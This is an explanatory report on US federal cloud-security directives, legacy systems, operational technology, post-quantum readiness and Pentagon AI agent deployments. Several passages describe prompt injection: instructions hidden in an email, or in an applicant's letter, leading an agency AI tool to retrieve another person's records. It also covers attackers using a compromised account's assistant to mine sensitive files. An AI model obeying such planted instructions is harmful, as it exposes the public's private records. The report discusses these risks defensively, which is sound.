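Patches don't correct insecure settings. An email service with no known flaws will still admit anyone with a stolen password if nobody has turned on a second login check. To address such weaknesses, CISA issued BOD 25-01 in December 2024, giving civilian agencies until June 20, 2025 to apply a list of security settings to their cloud office software. Most agencies missed the deadline, and eight months later most still lacked at least one of the settings.

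The settings matter for AI because software companies now build assistants into email and document programs, where the assistants work inside the same accounts.

### What CISA ordered

According to CISA's *BOD 25-01*, badly configured cloud services had recently led to compromises. The settings the order requires come from CISA's Secure Cloud Business Applications (SCuBA) project, which the agency created in response to the SolarWinds attack. For each product SCuBA covers, CISA publishes a "baseline" of mandatory and recommended settings, and the order requires only the mandatory ones.

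Agencies had to give CISA a list of their cloud tenants by February 21, 2025, start running CISA's checking tool by April 25, and apply every mandatory setting by June 20. A tenant is one customer's separate area within a shared cloud service, with its own accounts, files and settings. A new tenant needs all of these mandatory settings before an official can grant it an ATO.

In September 2025, CISA's list had 51 mandatory settings, all for Microsoft 365:

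| Microsoft product | Settings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entra ID (accounts and logins) | 20 | Only administrators can let an outside application into agency accounts |
| Exchange Online (email) | 10 | Staff see a warning on messages from outside |
| Defender (threat protection) | 8 | The agency keeps an audit log |
| Teams (chat and meetings) | 5 | Anonymous users cannot start meetings |
| Power Platform (apps that staff build) | 4 | Only administrators can create new environments |
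| SharePoint and OneDrive (file storage) | 4 | By default, only people the user names can open a shared file |

CISA had also drafted settings for Google Workspace and expected to make them mandatory in early 2025, but they were not on the list of required settings that September. The order therefore does little to protect the many AI products that agencies rent or build outside Microsoft's office software.

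CISA supplies a program called ScubaGear, which reads a tenant's configuration and reports which settings pass and which fail. It cannot evaluate some settings automatically, so it flags those for a manual check. An agency can let CISA run the scans, automate them itself, or upload the results every quarter.

An agency can still leave a setting off if an authorizing official accepts the risk for operational reasons. ScubaGear then marks the setting "omitted" and records the reason. An agency can omit a setting the same way if it has not bought the required license, because CISA did not require agencies to buy more licenses. CISA warned that omitting settings can create blind spots.

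### How many agencies complied

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported on the order in September 2026. The figures below come from an article about that report in the trade publication CyberScoop, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026).

| Date | Agencies missing at least one mandatory setting | Agencies with all of them |
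|---|---|---|
| June 2025 deadline | 88 of 102 (86 percent) | 14 |
| February 2026 | 78 of 102 (76 percent) | 24 |

Ten more agencies had all the settings in February than in June, so the inspectors' statement that "compliance with BOD 25-01 had not improved" is harsher than their own numbers justify. Progress was still slow, and at that pace the last agency would finish in 2031.

An agency counts as noncompliant if it misses a single mandatory setting, so an agency with 50 of the 51 settings counts the same as one with none. Suppose every agency had a 97 percent chance of applying each setting, independently of the others. The expected share of agencies with all 51 would be 0.97^51, or about 21 percent, which is close to the 24 percent in the February count.

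An agency that neglects one setting is likely to neglect others, so the settings are not independent and the true average could be well below 97 percent. But the inspectors' figures are compatible with agencies having done nearly all the work.

Starks's account also leaves unclear how the inspectors treated omitted settings. If they counted omissions as failures, some of the 78 agencies had documented a decision to accept a risk. If they counted them as passes, some of the 24 compliant agencies may lack protections that the order was meant to guarantee.

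The inspectors warned that the gaps make preventable attacks more likely. CyberScoop's account mentions no break-in that resulted from them.

GAO separately reviewed cloud security at the State Department, the Transportation Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) found that the four varied in how well they implemented three key practices and made sure that contractors followed them. One agency had fully implemented all three for two of its systems. GAO did not assess the agencies against the SCuBA list, so its results cannot confirm the inspectors' totals, but they suggest that the problems extend beyond one product's settings.

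### Three of the missed settings

The inspectors gave three examples of settings that agencies had not applied. CyberScoop did not report how many agencies missed each one.

The first blocks outdated login methods. Some older email programs sign in with only a username and password and cannot handle a request for further proof of identity. If a cloud service still accepts these methods, an attacker with a stolen password can use one to avoid the second check that the agency thinks covers everyone. Blocking them prevents this, but it can also break old scanners, scripts and mail programs, which may be why some agencies put it off.

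Multifactor authentication, the second example, requires users to prove their identity in more than one way, such as with a password and a code from a phone. It stops an attacker who has only the password. CISA requires a "phishing-resistant" form, such as a security key that responds only to the genuine website, because a fake login page can trick someone into handing over a code. Agencies that have not yet enforced this form for everyone must enforce another form of multifactor authentication in the meantime.

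An agency whose staff all use phone codes could therefore meet the interim requirement but not the stronger one. A failure in this area might mean that some accounts have no second check, or only that their second check is too weak to meet the stronger requirement.

The third example is a policy that requires the software to block sensitive information, including, at a minimum, credit card numbers, Social Security numbers and the taxpayer numbers issued to people who cannot get a Social Security number. This would stop an employee from accidentally emailing a spreadsheet of benefit applicants to a stranger. It would also hinder theft, though a careful thief could disguise the numbers or photograph the screen.

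### Assistants that can read what staff can read

Some AI chat tools have access only to the text that staff paste into them, but an assistant built into office software can generally search whatever the signed-in user can open, which may include years of email, shared folders and meeting notes.

If an agency has not enforced multifactor authentication, an attacker who buys a benefits office supervisor's stolen password could log in to the supervisor's account. Instead of searching thousands of messages by guessing at file names and keywords, the attacker could ask an AI assistant to summarize every document that mentions applicants' bank details. The assistant would be working normally, and to security staff the request may look like the supervisor's own work.

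The file-sharing settings matter for a similar reason. If an office shares its folders with the whole department by default, few colleagues will come across them, but an AI assistant can search them all in seconds. Careless sharing that did little harm for years can become a serious leak once an attacker compromises a single account. CISA's default of sharing only with named people limits this risk, though changing the default does not necessarily correct folders that staff shared earlier.

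Two other settings in the order help limit shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the agency's approval. They allow only administrators to register applications or consent to them. If an employee wants an outside company's AI note-taker to read her mailbox and calendar, the request goes to an administrator, who can refuse it. Without these settings, she could grant that access herself by clicking "accept", and the agency could have several unapproved AI tools reading its email that might not appear in its AI inventory.

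None of the 51 settings mentions AI, and none would stop an assistant from following instructions that a stranger hid in an email. The warning on messages from outside is for human readers, and an assistant may ignore it. The settings mainly limit who can use the assistant and how much it can reach. Those limits also matter for AI agents that can act on what they find. No public audit seems to have tested how much the missing settings expose the assistants that agencies already use.

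### What happens when an agency ignores an order

OMB is responsible for holding agencies accountable when they ignore a directive. The Senate committee that handled FISMA expected OMB to use its budget powers and control of security policy to do this, according to GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020).

The inspector general concluded that CISA "lacks the authority necessary to require full and timely implementation" of its directives. The directives are legally binding, so CISA can require implementation, but it cannot punish agencies that don't comply.

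Officials have known for years that CISA has little means of punishing agencies that do not comply. *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* (FCW, 2019) reported that Jeanette Manfra, then a senior CISA official, said the agency could not fine anyone and was not going to cut another agency off from the internet. Ari Schwartz, who worked on cybersecurity at the White House when Congress was drafting the law, told FCW, "No one goes to FISMA jail."

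Schwartz called OMB's power over budgets "the biggest hammer," but he pointed out that cutting a struggling agency's budget takes away money it needs to comply, while giving it extra money could encourage other agencies to miss deadlines too. He thought public embarrassment and questions from Congress worked better than penalties. Manfra partly agreed. She had found that a progress report from the department helped an agency's security chief get support from senior management.

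Embarrassment can push agencies to comply only if someone knows which ones fell short, and CyberScoop's account of the inspectors' findings names none of the 78. A public list of agencies without multifactor authentication would help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold the names, but members of Congress could ask for them in confidence.

OMB should already have a status report on the order. CISA had to send one to OMB, the secretary of homeland security and the national cyber director within a year of issuing the order, by December 2025. There is no public sign that OMB has used its budget powers against an agency that fell short. The head of a noncompliant agency could act without waiting for OMB, since FISMA makes agency heads responsible for their agencies' security.

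### How earlier orders fared

CISA and its predecessor had the same legal powers for every earlier directive, but the results differed widely. The table uses data from GAO's 2020 review and leaves out the 2015 patching order.

| Order | What agencies had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network devices (2016) | Secure vulnerable firewalls and similar equipment within 45 days | About half the devices in six months; agencies reported finishing in October 2018, about two years late |
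| Kaspersky products (2017) | Find the products, plan their removal and start removing them within 90 days | By April 2018 all agencies reported that they had none left |
| Email and web security (2017) | Encrypt connections, and block email that falsely appears to come from the agency, within a year at most | By May 2019 each requirement was 83 to 99 percent complete, but only 7 percent of agencies met all of them |
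| High-value assets (2018) | Fix major weaknesses in the most important systems within 30 days of an assessment | Agencies missed the deadline for 160 of 196 weaknesses |

The Kaspersky order was the clearest success, but also the easiest, since ten of the 12 agencies GAO sampled reported having no Kaspersky products to remove. Congress later wrote the ban into law. Securing the network devices took much longer because agencies had to replace a lot of old equipment, some of it essential to their work. Many weaknesses in high-value assets required new network designs, which no agency could finish in a month.

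These differences suggest that the lack of penalties is only part of the problem. Even without the threat of penalties from CISA, agencies removed a banned product within months, but they took years to make changes that needed new equipment, outside suppliers or specialist staff.

The email and web order is the closest parallel to BOD 25-01, because it also required many settings across many systems. GAO analyzed scans of 83 agencies. In March 2018, three met every requirement due by then, and in October, six did. The total was still six in May 2019, because three more agencies had reached full compliance and three others had dropped out. An agency could fall out of compliance by putting a new website online without the right settings.

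Agencies also depended on suppliers. More than 50 used email companies that would not let them switch off an outdated form of encryption, and Homeland Security had to grant a temporary exception seven months after the deadline. A visitor to a typical government website in 2019 was much more likely to get a secure connection than the 7 percent figure implies. That figure makes the order look like a failure because it is a strict all-or-nothing measure. Officials were pleased with the gains, according to FCW.

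Eight months after the cloud order's deadline, 24 percent of agencies were fully compliant, compared with 7 percent by the same strict measure seven months after the email order's last deadline. The comparison is rough because the orders had different numbers of requirements and covered different systems, but it suggests that a low rate of full compliance is normal for orders of this kind. The email order also shows that reaching full compliance once is not enough, and Microsoft changes its products often.

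Some of the better results in the table may be overstated, because CISA relied on agencies' own reports for the network devices, Kaspersky products and high-value assets and did not verify them independently. Homeland Security reported that every agency had finished the network device order, but two of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample could not demonstrate that they had. Officials told GAO that their scans could not reach inside agencies' networks and that they lacked the staff to check by hand.

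GAO recommended a strategy for checking a selection of agencies' claims, and Homeland Security adopted one in 2021. GAO lists all four recommendations from the review as implemented. ScubaGear goes further than GAO asked because it can scan every tenant an agency connects, though some settings still need a manual check. Without such scans, outsiders might know only how many agencies said they had complied.

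The scans still depend on agencies listing all their tenants and on the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program, whose dashboards display the results. In a review of that program, GAO recommended that CISA fix data quality problems and update its guidance on tracking cloud assets. GAO reported in 2026 that some agencies had not fully implemented the program because they lacked guidance.

### Fewer people at CISA

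CISA had too few staff to oversee its directives even before the recent cuts. Under the order on high-value assets, its own assessors should have completed 142 assessments a year, but they completed 61 in fiscal year 2018 and 73 in 2019. The program's manager told GAO that the department did not have enough resources. By 2021 Homeland Security had simplified the assessments and added staff, and officials expected to catch up.

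CISA has since lost about a third of its workforce. By August, nearly 1,000 employees had quit or been fired since President Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). In a November message to constituents, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said the workforce had fallen from nearly 3,400 to roughly 2,200, according to *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (Newsroom America, 2026). That would be a loss of about 1,200, so either more people left after August or the two counts differ in what they include.

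In August 2026, five House Democrats on the Homeland Security Committee asked GAO to study the effects of workforce cuts at CISA (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). They wrote that little was known about how the cuts had affected the agency or how it had replaced the lost expertise. GAO confirmed that it had received the request, but had not yet decided whether to do the study.

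CISA did not respond to Greig's questions about the letter. The administration's answer has come mainly from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, who told the committee in June that CISA needed 2,800 people to meet its mission and that the department had a plan to rebuild the agency over the next year. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, had already announced plans to hire about 300 people. At a hearing in November, Mullin insisted that CISA had "not missed a mission," but he could not say how many fully onboarded employees it had.

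Mullin's two statements are hard to reconcile. If Walkinshaw's figure is right, CISA is about 600 people short of the number Mullin said it needed. An agency of that size can keep its most urgent work going while delaying or dropping less visible work, which may include helping other agencies correct their cloud settings.

The White House's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 also conflicts with the promise to rebuild CISA. It would eliminate nearly 900 more positions and cut more than $700 million from the agency. But CyberScoop reported in the summer of 2026 that Russell Vought, the director of OMB, was open to re-staffing it.

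Three Democrats introduced a bill in September that would make CISA assess what workforce it needs (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). After the party's gains in the November midterms, CISA's cuts were set to get closer attention (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats’ midterm sweep puts CISA cuts, intelligence disputes under scrutiny*). Experienced people were still leaving, including Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's response to software flaws and was about to depart after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

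There is little evidence that CISA's staff cuts caused the poor results on cloud settings. The number of fully compliant agencies rose between June 2025 and February 2026, although CISA had far fewer people than before. Progress might have been faster with more staff, but no public source seems to have measured this. Lawmakers cited complaints about slower service from CISA, but these came from industry and state and local officials, not federal agencies.

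The order requires CISA's remaining staff to keep the list of settings current, help agencies install the tools, run scans for agencies that choose this option, and review every deviation an agency submits. A baseline that CISA does not update within a year automatically drops out of the order. If CISA has too few people to revise the Microsoft baseline on time, its settings will no longer be mandatory.

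## Legacy systems that cannot be secured quickly

Some federal systems take years to secure properly, because their makers have stopped updating them or because they predate modern security. These legacy systems hold many of the records that agencies want AI tools to use, such as tax accounts, patient files and payroll data.

### Why an old system is hard to defend

Systems often become hard to secure when the maker stops supporting a product. Researchers and attackers keep finding flaws in it, but nobody writes patches, so the number of open flaws keeps growing. CISA's three-day patch window is little use when there is no patch to install. The agency running the system could isolate it or switch it off, but switching it off is often not possible because the public depends on it.

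Old systems are also hard to secure because the people who understand their code are retiring. Many of these systems use COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, or assembly language, which spells out a processor's instructions one at a time. Few programmers now learn either. According to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), a review of federal legacy systems, the developers and technical experts who maintain one Defense Department system are over 60 on average. When nobody fully understands a program, even a small security fix might break it, so managers tend to leave it alone.

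Logins are another weakness because an old system may accept only a password, with no second proof of identity. One agency told GAO that its system could not support multifactor authentication or advanced encryption. Staff may also share an administrator's password, so investigators can't tell who used the account. Sometimes they share it because other programs use the same password and would stop working if anybody changed it.

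Old systems also tend to keep poor logs. A system might record that someone signed in but not which files they opened, or be unable to send its logs to the agency's monitoring software. An intruder could copy records for months unnoticed.

Agencies can compensate for much of this by putting an old system on a separate network, requiring staff to reach it through a modern login page, and monitoring its traffic. These defenses work best when very few things connect to the system.

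### What changes when an AI tool connects

Suppose the housing agency with the grant applications tool keeps its applicants' records on a system from the 1980s. Until now, an attacker who wanted those records had to get into the internal network and then find a way around an unfamiliar program. The AI tool reads letters from the public and also needs access to the old records, so it creates a path from those letters to the records.

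The agency could give the tool a service account on the old system. If that system can only grant access to all records or none, the tool gets all of them. An applicant who hides instructions in a letter might get the tool to look up another person's file. The old system's log, if there is one, would show only that the service account had signed in as usual. The account's password may also sit in a settings file for years, where an attacker could find it.

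The agency can reduce these risks by placing a small modern program between the tool and the old system. The program could do what the old system can't by releasing one applicant's record at a time, refusing any request to change data, and logging everything, but someone has to build and maintain it.

Alternatively, the agency could copy the records to a modern database every night and let the tool read the copy. The tool never connects to the old system, so nobody can use it to damage the originals, and the new database can have proper logins and logs. But the agency would then have two sets of records to protect, and the copy may lose access rules that the old software enforced. The copy would also be up to a day out of date, which matters if a caseworker corrected an applicant's income that morning.

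An AI tool that writes summaries is probably safer using a copy of the legacy data that contains only the fields it needs. A tool that updates records needs some connection to the original. No public audit seems to have examined how agencies connect AI tools to their legacy systems, so it is unclear which approach is more common.

### GAO's list of 11 systems

GAO asked 24 large agencies to each name the three systems they most needed to modernize, and ended up with 69 systems. It scored each one on 16 attributes, including age, vendor support, security risk and cost, and picked the 11 with the highest scores. It withheld their names for security reasons.

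| Department or agency | What the system does | Age in years | Known flaws that only modernization can fix? | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Personnel and payroll | 41 | No | 2031 |
| Commerce | Financial management | 30 | No | October 2026 |
| Defense | Managing and paying contracts | 60 | Yes | No date |
| Energy | Human resources | 25 | Yes | No date |
| Health and Human Services | Patient care at Indian Health Service facilities | 55 | Yes | 2035 |
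| Homeland Security | Biometric identity checks | 30 | Yes | September 2026 |
| Interior | Remote operation of dams and power plants | 23 | Yes | August 2027 |
| Transportation | Aeronautical information | 31 | Yes | 2030 |
| Treasury (IRS) | Business tax accounts | 59 | No | No date |
| Treasury (IRS) | Taxpayer cases and refund status | 51 | No | No date |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Radiation monitoring | 51 | Yes | Late 2027 or late 2028 (GAO gives both) |

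The 11 systems cost about $754 million a year to run. Seven have known vulnerabilities that the agencies can't fix without modernizing the systems, and eight can't meet OMB's zero trust requirements. Only three have complete modernization plans, and Defense and Energy have no plan at all.

A system's age alone is a poor guide to its security risk. The IRS's business tax system dates from 1965, but its oldest hardware is a year old, vendors still support its software, and the IRS considers its cybersecurity risk low. The Interior Department's system is the youngest on the list, but vendors no longer support any part of it.

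Six of the seven agencies with unfixable flaws said they were taking steps to reduce the risk. The Department of Energy reported that it was not, although its system stores personal information on all its employees and contractor staff. The department later wrote that it applies the latest patches to the system's hardware and software. Both statements could be true, because a patch can't correct a weakness in a system's basic design.

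Agencies reported unfixable flaws in 18 of the 69 systems and were not reducing the risk in three of those 18. The agencies supplied these figures themselves and were naming their worst systems, so the typical federal system is probably in better shape.

Nobody knows how many legacy systems the government has. OMB doesn't require agencies to report how much of their IT spending goes to them, and agencies define the term differently. The Defense Department counts a system as legacy when it is due to retire within three years. Taken literally, that definition would exclude the department's 60-year-old contract system, which has no retirement date.

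### Progress since 2019

GAO made a similar list of 10 systems in 2019. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of them, at Defense, the Office of Personnel Management and the Small Business Administration. Two others, at Interior and Health and Human Services, are also on the new list. Of the 65 systems from which GAO chose the 2019 list, agencies had finished 28, were working on 34 and had not started three.

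The target dates for the Homeland Security and Commerce systems have passed, but no public report seems to confirm whether either department met its date. The most recent figures concern the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created to pay for this kind of modernization. The fund had spent $1.03 billion on 68 projects by 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The Technology Modernization Fund has saved little* (2026), and agencies had canceled seven of them. The projects had saved about $13.5 million by June 2025, against an eventual target of roughly $1.06 billion. Savings don't measure security, though, and 37 of the projects were never expected to save money.

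GAO recommended in 2016 that OMB direct agencies to identify the old systems they need to modernize or replace. In March 2024 OMB said it had met the intent of the recommendation, but GAO disagreed and has now suggested that Congress require modernization plans by law. Kevin Walsh, who directed the 2025 review, said in a GAO podcast that the government has been putting the problem off (GAO, 2025).

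### The system that runs dams

Interior's system shows that a fairly small project can take nine years. The Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water in the western states, uses it to operate certain dams and power plants remotely. It has 46 users, costs $2.3 million a year to run and has not had a major upgrade in 21 years.

The bureau began replacing it in 2018 and planned to finish in 2020. That July the old system had a major failure and needed a full recovery. In August 2022 the department revoked the system's ATO because staff had not dealt with its security risks. The department restored the ATO in September 2023 on condition that staff fix certain problems by March 2024. They fixed the six most urgent by then and moved the deadline for the rest to March 2025, when the conditional ATO was due to expire. GAO's July 2025 review does not record what happened next.

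In April 2023, Interior fired the contractor working on the replacement for failing to perform. Its investigators found security weaknesses and incomplete specifications in the contract. The bureau had spent about $4.2 million, including roughly $2 million on that contract, and judged that it could not reuse the contractor's work. Some of the new communications equipment was already obsolete. A second attempt began in 2024, with a budget of $6.7 million and a completion date of August 2027.

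The system had no ATO for 13 months, and GAO does not mention anyone switching it off. The approval process worked as intended by identifying an unacceptable risk, but an official can't easily shut down the controls of a dam. The department instead relied on isolating the system, which has no connection to the internet, the department's network or any other system. GAO reported no break-in.

That isolation would end if the bureau connected an AI tool to the system, for example to predict equipment failures from live readings. A link that only sends data out would preserve most of the protection. GAO mentions no plan to connect AI to this system.

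### Computers that control physical equipment

The dam system is an example of operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment. Agencies also use OT in heating systems, hospital equipment and laboratories, and much of it is connected to a network. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) reports that attackers disrupted water utilities in July 2026 by changing passwords, which disconnected the controllers that run the utilities' equipment.

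In December 2023, OMB told agencies to list their networked OT and "Internet of Things" devices, such as building sensors, by September 2024. GAO (2024) reported that nine agencies already expected to miss that deadline. Two years after it passed, in September 2026, GAO checked 22 civilian agencies:

| Requirement | Agencies that had met it |
|---|---|
| Create an inventory | 15 of 22 |
| Keep it up to date | 11 of 22 |
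| Include all the required details for each device | 10 of 22 |
| All three | 7 of 22 |

Agencies blamed technical limits, a lack of resources and competing priorities. OMB shares some of the responsibility because it had not issued guidance on these devices for fiscal year 2026, which ended the day GAO published its findings. GAO recommended that OMB update the guidance and check that agencies follow it. OMB did not comment.

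An agency without an inventory may still have secure devices. Agencies were also supposed to report waivers for devices that fall short of federal security standards, and none had reported any. With so many inventories incomplete, it seems more likely that agencies have not checked their devices than that every device meets the standards.

On October 6, 2026, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, a group of security companies and infrastructure operators, asked CISA to issue a binding directive on federal OT (Starks, 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). The coalition wants each agency to name an official responsible for OT security, because responsibility for the equipment is often unclear between the chief information officer and the people who manage the buildings. The directive would also set minimum security practices, drawing on goals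 CISA has published since 2022.

The coalition argued that AI makes the matter urgent because attackers need less skill to find weak points and move through a poorly segmented network. It also pointed out that CISA lacks an overall view of the operational technology (OT) in civilian agencies. The General Services Administration alone owns or leases about 8,000 properties. Michael Garcia, the coalition's policy director and a former CISA employee, conceded that some of the agencies' OT is "trivial."

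Some of the coalition's members sell security products, so they could profit from such an order. But naming a responsible official would be easy and would fix a gap. The minimum practices would be harder to achieve. Old equipment already held up the 2016 order on network devices, and OT is often older still. An agency may have to shut down a building or power plant to replace it. The coalition did not argue that a directive would have prevented the attacks on water utilities. CISA has not said whether it will issue one, though Garcia thought it increasingly saw the need.

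### Encryption that a quantum computer could break

Agencies rely on encryption to protect data as it travels between systems, including the data they send to AI services. Much of this encryption depends on math problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve, such as finding the two prime numbers whose product is a number hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than an ordinary computer, and a large enough one could solve these. An attacker who had one could read the data or impersonate a trusted user.

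Today's quantum computers are too small to break current encryption. Most industry experts expect a capable one eventually, possibly as soon as the 2030s, according to GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), but their estimates vary widely. The danger starts earlier, because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once such a computer exists. A personnel file copied in 2026 that needs to stay private for 25 years is at risk if a capable computer exists before 2051.

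The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that relies on problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. GAO examined whether 24 large agencies had prepared for the switch. They were supposed to list the systems that use vulnerable encryption, estimate the cost of the change, and test the new methods. None had fully completed all three steps, and only one had fully completed any of them, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026).

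GAO published its findings on October 6, 2026, but the audit ran from February 2024 to September 2025, so the findings are more than a year old and agencies may have made progress since. In June 2026, OMB gave agencies until the end of October to write plans for moving to post-quantum cryptography, starting with their most critical systems. NIST then published a roadmap for the transition (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*). No public source seems to show how many agencies finished their plans on time.

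GAO attributed the delays partly to a shortage of cryptography experts and the lack of a process for building the inventories. Most inventories left out some of the agency's most important systems. One department, with more than 4 million devices on its unclassified systems, struggled to find a workable method. Legacy systems are likely to be the slowest to convert because their encryption may be embedded in code that nobody has examined for decades, whereas the maker of a modern product can switch its encryption in a routine update.

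Attackers have easier ways to get an agency's records today than waiting for a quantum computer, such as stealing a password. An agency with limited staff would be right to fix its logins first, as long as it also starts listing its vulnerable encryption, which is slow work.

### How the United Kingdom compares

The British government has better figures on its old systems than the US government does. British departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, according to *Government cyber resilience* (2025) by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament. Of the 228, 63 had the highest risk rating, which covers operational as well as security problems, and 120 had no fully funded plan to fix them.

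Until 2023, British government departments assessed their own security against minimum standards. Officials learned not to rely on these assessments, and the government introduced GovAssure, in which departments rate their most important systems against a standard framework and independent reviewers check the answers. In the first year, 35 departments rated 72 critical systems. Reviewers examined 58 of them and found low maturity in several basic controls, including keeping track of equipment, monitoring systems and planning for attacks. Officials told ministers that the risk to the government was extremely high.

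GovAssure left out legacy systems because many of its recommended controls can't apply to them. The government therefore had independent evidence on its important newer systems but only departments' brief self-assessments for the oldest ones. The audit office concluded that the government did not know how vulnerable its legacy systems were to attack.

Money and staff were short in Britain too. One in three cybersecurity jobs in central government was vacant or held by a temporary worker in 2023–24, and some departments had cut back security programs to pay for other priorities.

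The UK government has since come to rely less on orders and more on central services that departments want to use, as Poireault (2026) reported in *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit*. One service scans thousands of public bodies for about a thousand kinds of weakness that outsiders can see, and alerts whoever can fix them. Breandán Knowlton-Hung, a senior security official, said the service had cut the median time to fix flaws affecting internet domains from about 50 days to eight, without the fixes being ordered.

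This is an official's description of his own program, and domain flaws are usually quick to fix once somebody notices them. An outside scan also can't replace a 40-year-old payroll system. But the result suggests that some delays happen because nobody told the right person, and a service can solve that problem more cheaply than an order can. CISA already scans agencies' public systems, so the US government could copy the idea without a new law if CISA has enough staff.

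Britain has made less visible progress on legacy systems themselves. In June 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that outdated and insecure systems were still common across the public sector. In October, almost two years after the audit, the government promised an action plan by the end of the year for setting up a taskforce on the problem, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

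### Can AI help replace old code?

AI might also make legacy systems easier to replace. Language models can explain what a COBOL program does, write tests for it and translate it into a modern language. That would ease the shortage of people who know the code. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, has relied on one developer, who is eligible to retire, to support some of the software in its radiation monitoring system.

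The best federal evidence is a trial at the Defense Department. Its contract system runs on COBOL and assembly language from the 1960s, and the department has been trying to replace it for 25 years. A technical study in September 2024 recommended automated code translation, and the department began testing tools that convert the code into a modern language. GAO does not describe these tools as AI, and some translation software follows fixed rules. GAO also reported no results, so the trial is evidence only that the department thought the idea worth testing.

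The department expects modernization to cost $60 million to $90 million and save $870,000 to $2.6 million a year, so it would take at least 23 years to pay for itself. If AI could translate the code cheaply enough to halve the project's cost, the minimum would fall to under 12 years, which might persuade officials who have turned down the project in favor of other priorities.

The new program must also do exactly what the old one did, including decades of policy changes that may exist only in the code. The usual test is to run both versions on the same contracts and compare every payment. AI can help write and run these comparisons, but someone still has to decide whether a difference is an error in the new version or an old mistake that the department should stop making.

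Problems other than code, such as funding and planning, were the main obstacle in several of the cases GAO described. The Indian Health Service's new patient records system, which will cost $4 billion to $5.9 billion, slipped by five years because of funding. Interior's contractor failed to deliver. Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernize its health records because of problems with planning, cost and delays, and many staff disliked the fourth. AI might shorten some of the modernization work, but agencies would still have to get funding and persuade hospitals to change how they keep records.

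Translating the code also doesn't make a system secure. If the old program let every user see every record and kept no log, a faithful copy in a modern language would do the same. Security improves through the work that follows, such as adding modern logins, logs and narrower permissions, and moving to software that still gets patches. The Defense Department plans to translate the code, upgrade its contract database and move the system to the cloud. Officials estimated that this would take two to three years once they had the money, which they had failed to get for fiscal year 2025.

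## AI agents that agencies run themselves

An AI agent needs access to records, email or other software to do its work, so an agency can't protect it by cutting most of its connections, as it can with an old system. Even so, agencies have offered agents to large numbers of staff since December 2025, especially in the military. No agency or auditor seems to have publicly confirmed that an attacker compromised one of the government's own AI systems, though such an attack could easily go unnoticed.

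### What the Pentagon has deployed

The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The department added Grok and ChatGPT in August 2026. Staff may use ChatGPT there with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*).

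James Mazol, a senior research official, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used the platform and that about half a million seem to use generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days after he spoke, Graham (2026) cited another senior official for a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That weekly count exceeds Mazol's total, so the two officials must have counted differently or used data from different dates.

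In March 2026 the Pentagon released Agent Designer, a Gemini tool that lets staff build an agent by describing what they want in plain English. By mid-April staff had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). In June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2026), put the number of agents in the hundreds of thousands. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, which Google sponsored, gives more than half a million, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product.

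Agents do less work than these totals suggest. The April figures come to about 11 sessions per agent, so many agents were probably tried a few times and then left unused. Many are also closer to customized chatbots than to software that acts by itself. At a Tinker Air Force Base workshop, instructors showed staff how to build an agent that relies on a single document, such as the rules on dress and appearance, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*. An attacker would gain little by hijacking such an agent.

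Other agents handle more sensitive material. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes agents that carry out multi-step tasks, draw on various data sources, turn sensitive images into memos and help analyze financial data. Staff can share an agent with their team. It is less clear whether these agents can send messages or change records without human involvement, which matters more for security than how many agents there are.

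The agents have an ATO for unclassified work, unlike most of the AI uses that inspectors examined at Agriculture. An anonymous Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the ATO shows the system meets "rigorous security controls." But officials could hardly have reviewed each agent, which would have meant nearly 3,000 reviews a day, so they presumably approved the platform and the limits it places on every agent. If those limits are tight, an inexperienced user's mistakes in building an agent don't matter much.

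Pentagon officials have also warned against moving too slowly. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the CDAO, described AI adoption as a race and said the military could not take five to 10 years to bring in something new. His colleague Robert Malpass praised the testers who evaluate the safety and reliability of AI workflows, and said he was on "team 'Go Fast.'" The department has not published the testers' results, at least not prominently, so outsiders can't judge how well the safeguards work.

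In September, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents. He stressed a shortage of computing power rather than security. Mazol said the department would also extend frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, to its secret and top secret networks.

### Civilian agencies are further behind

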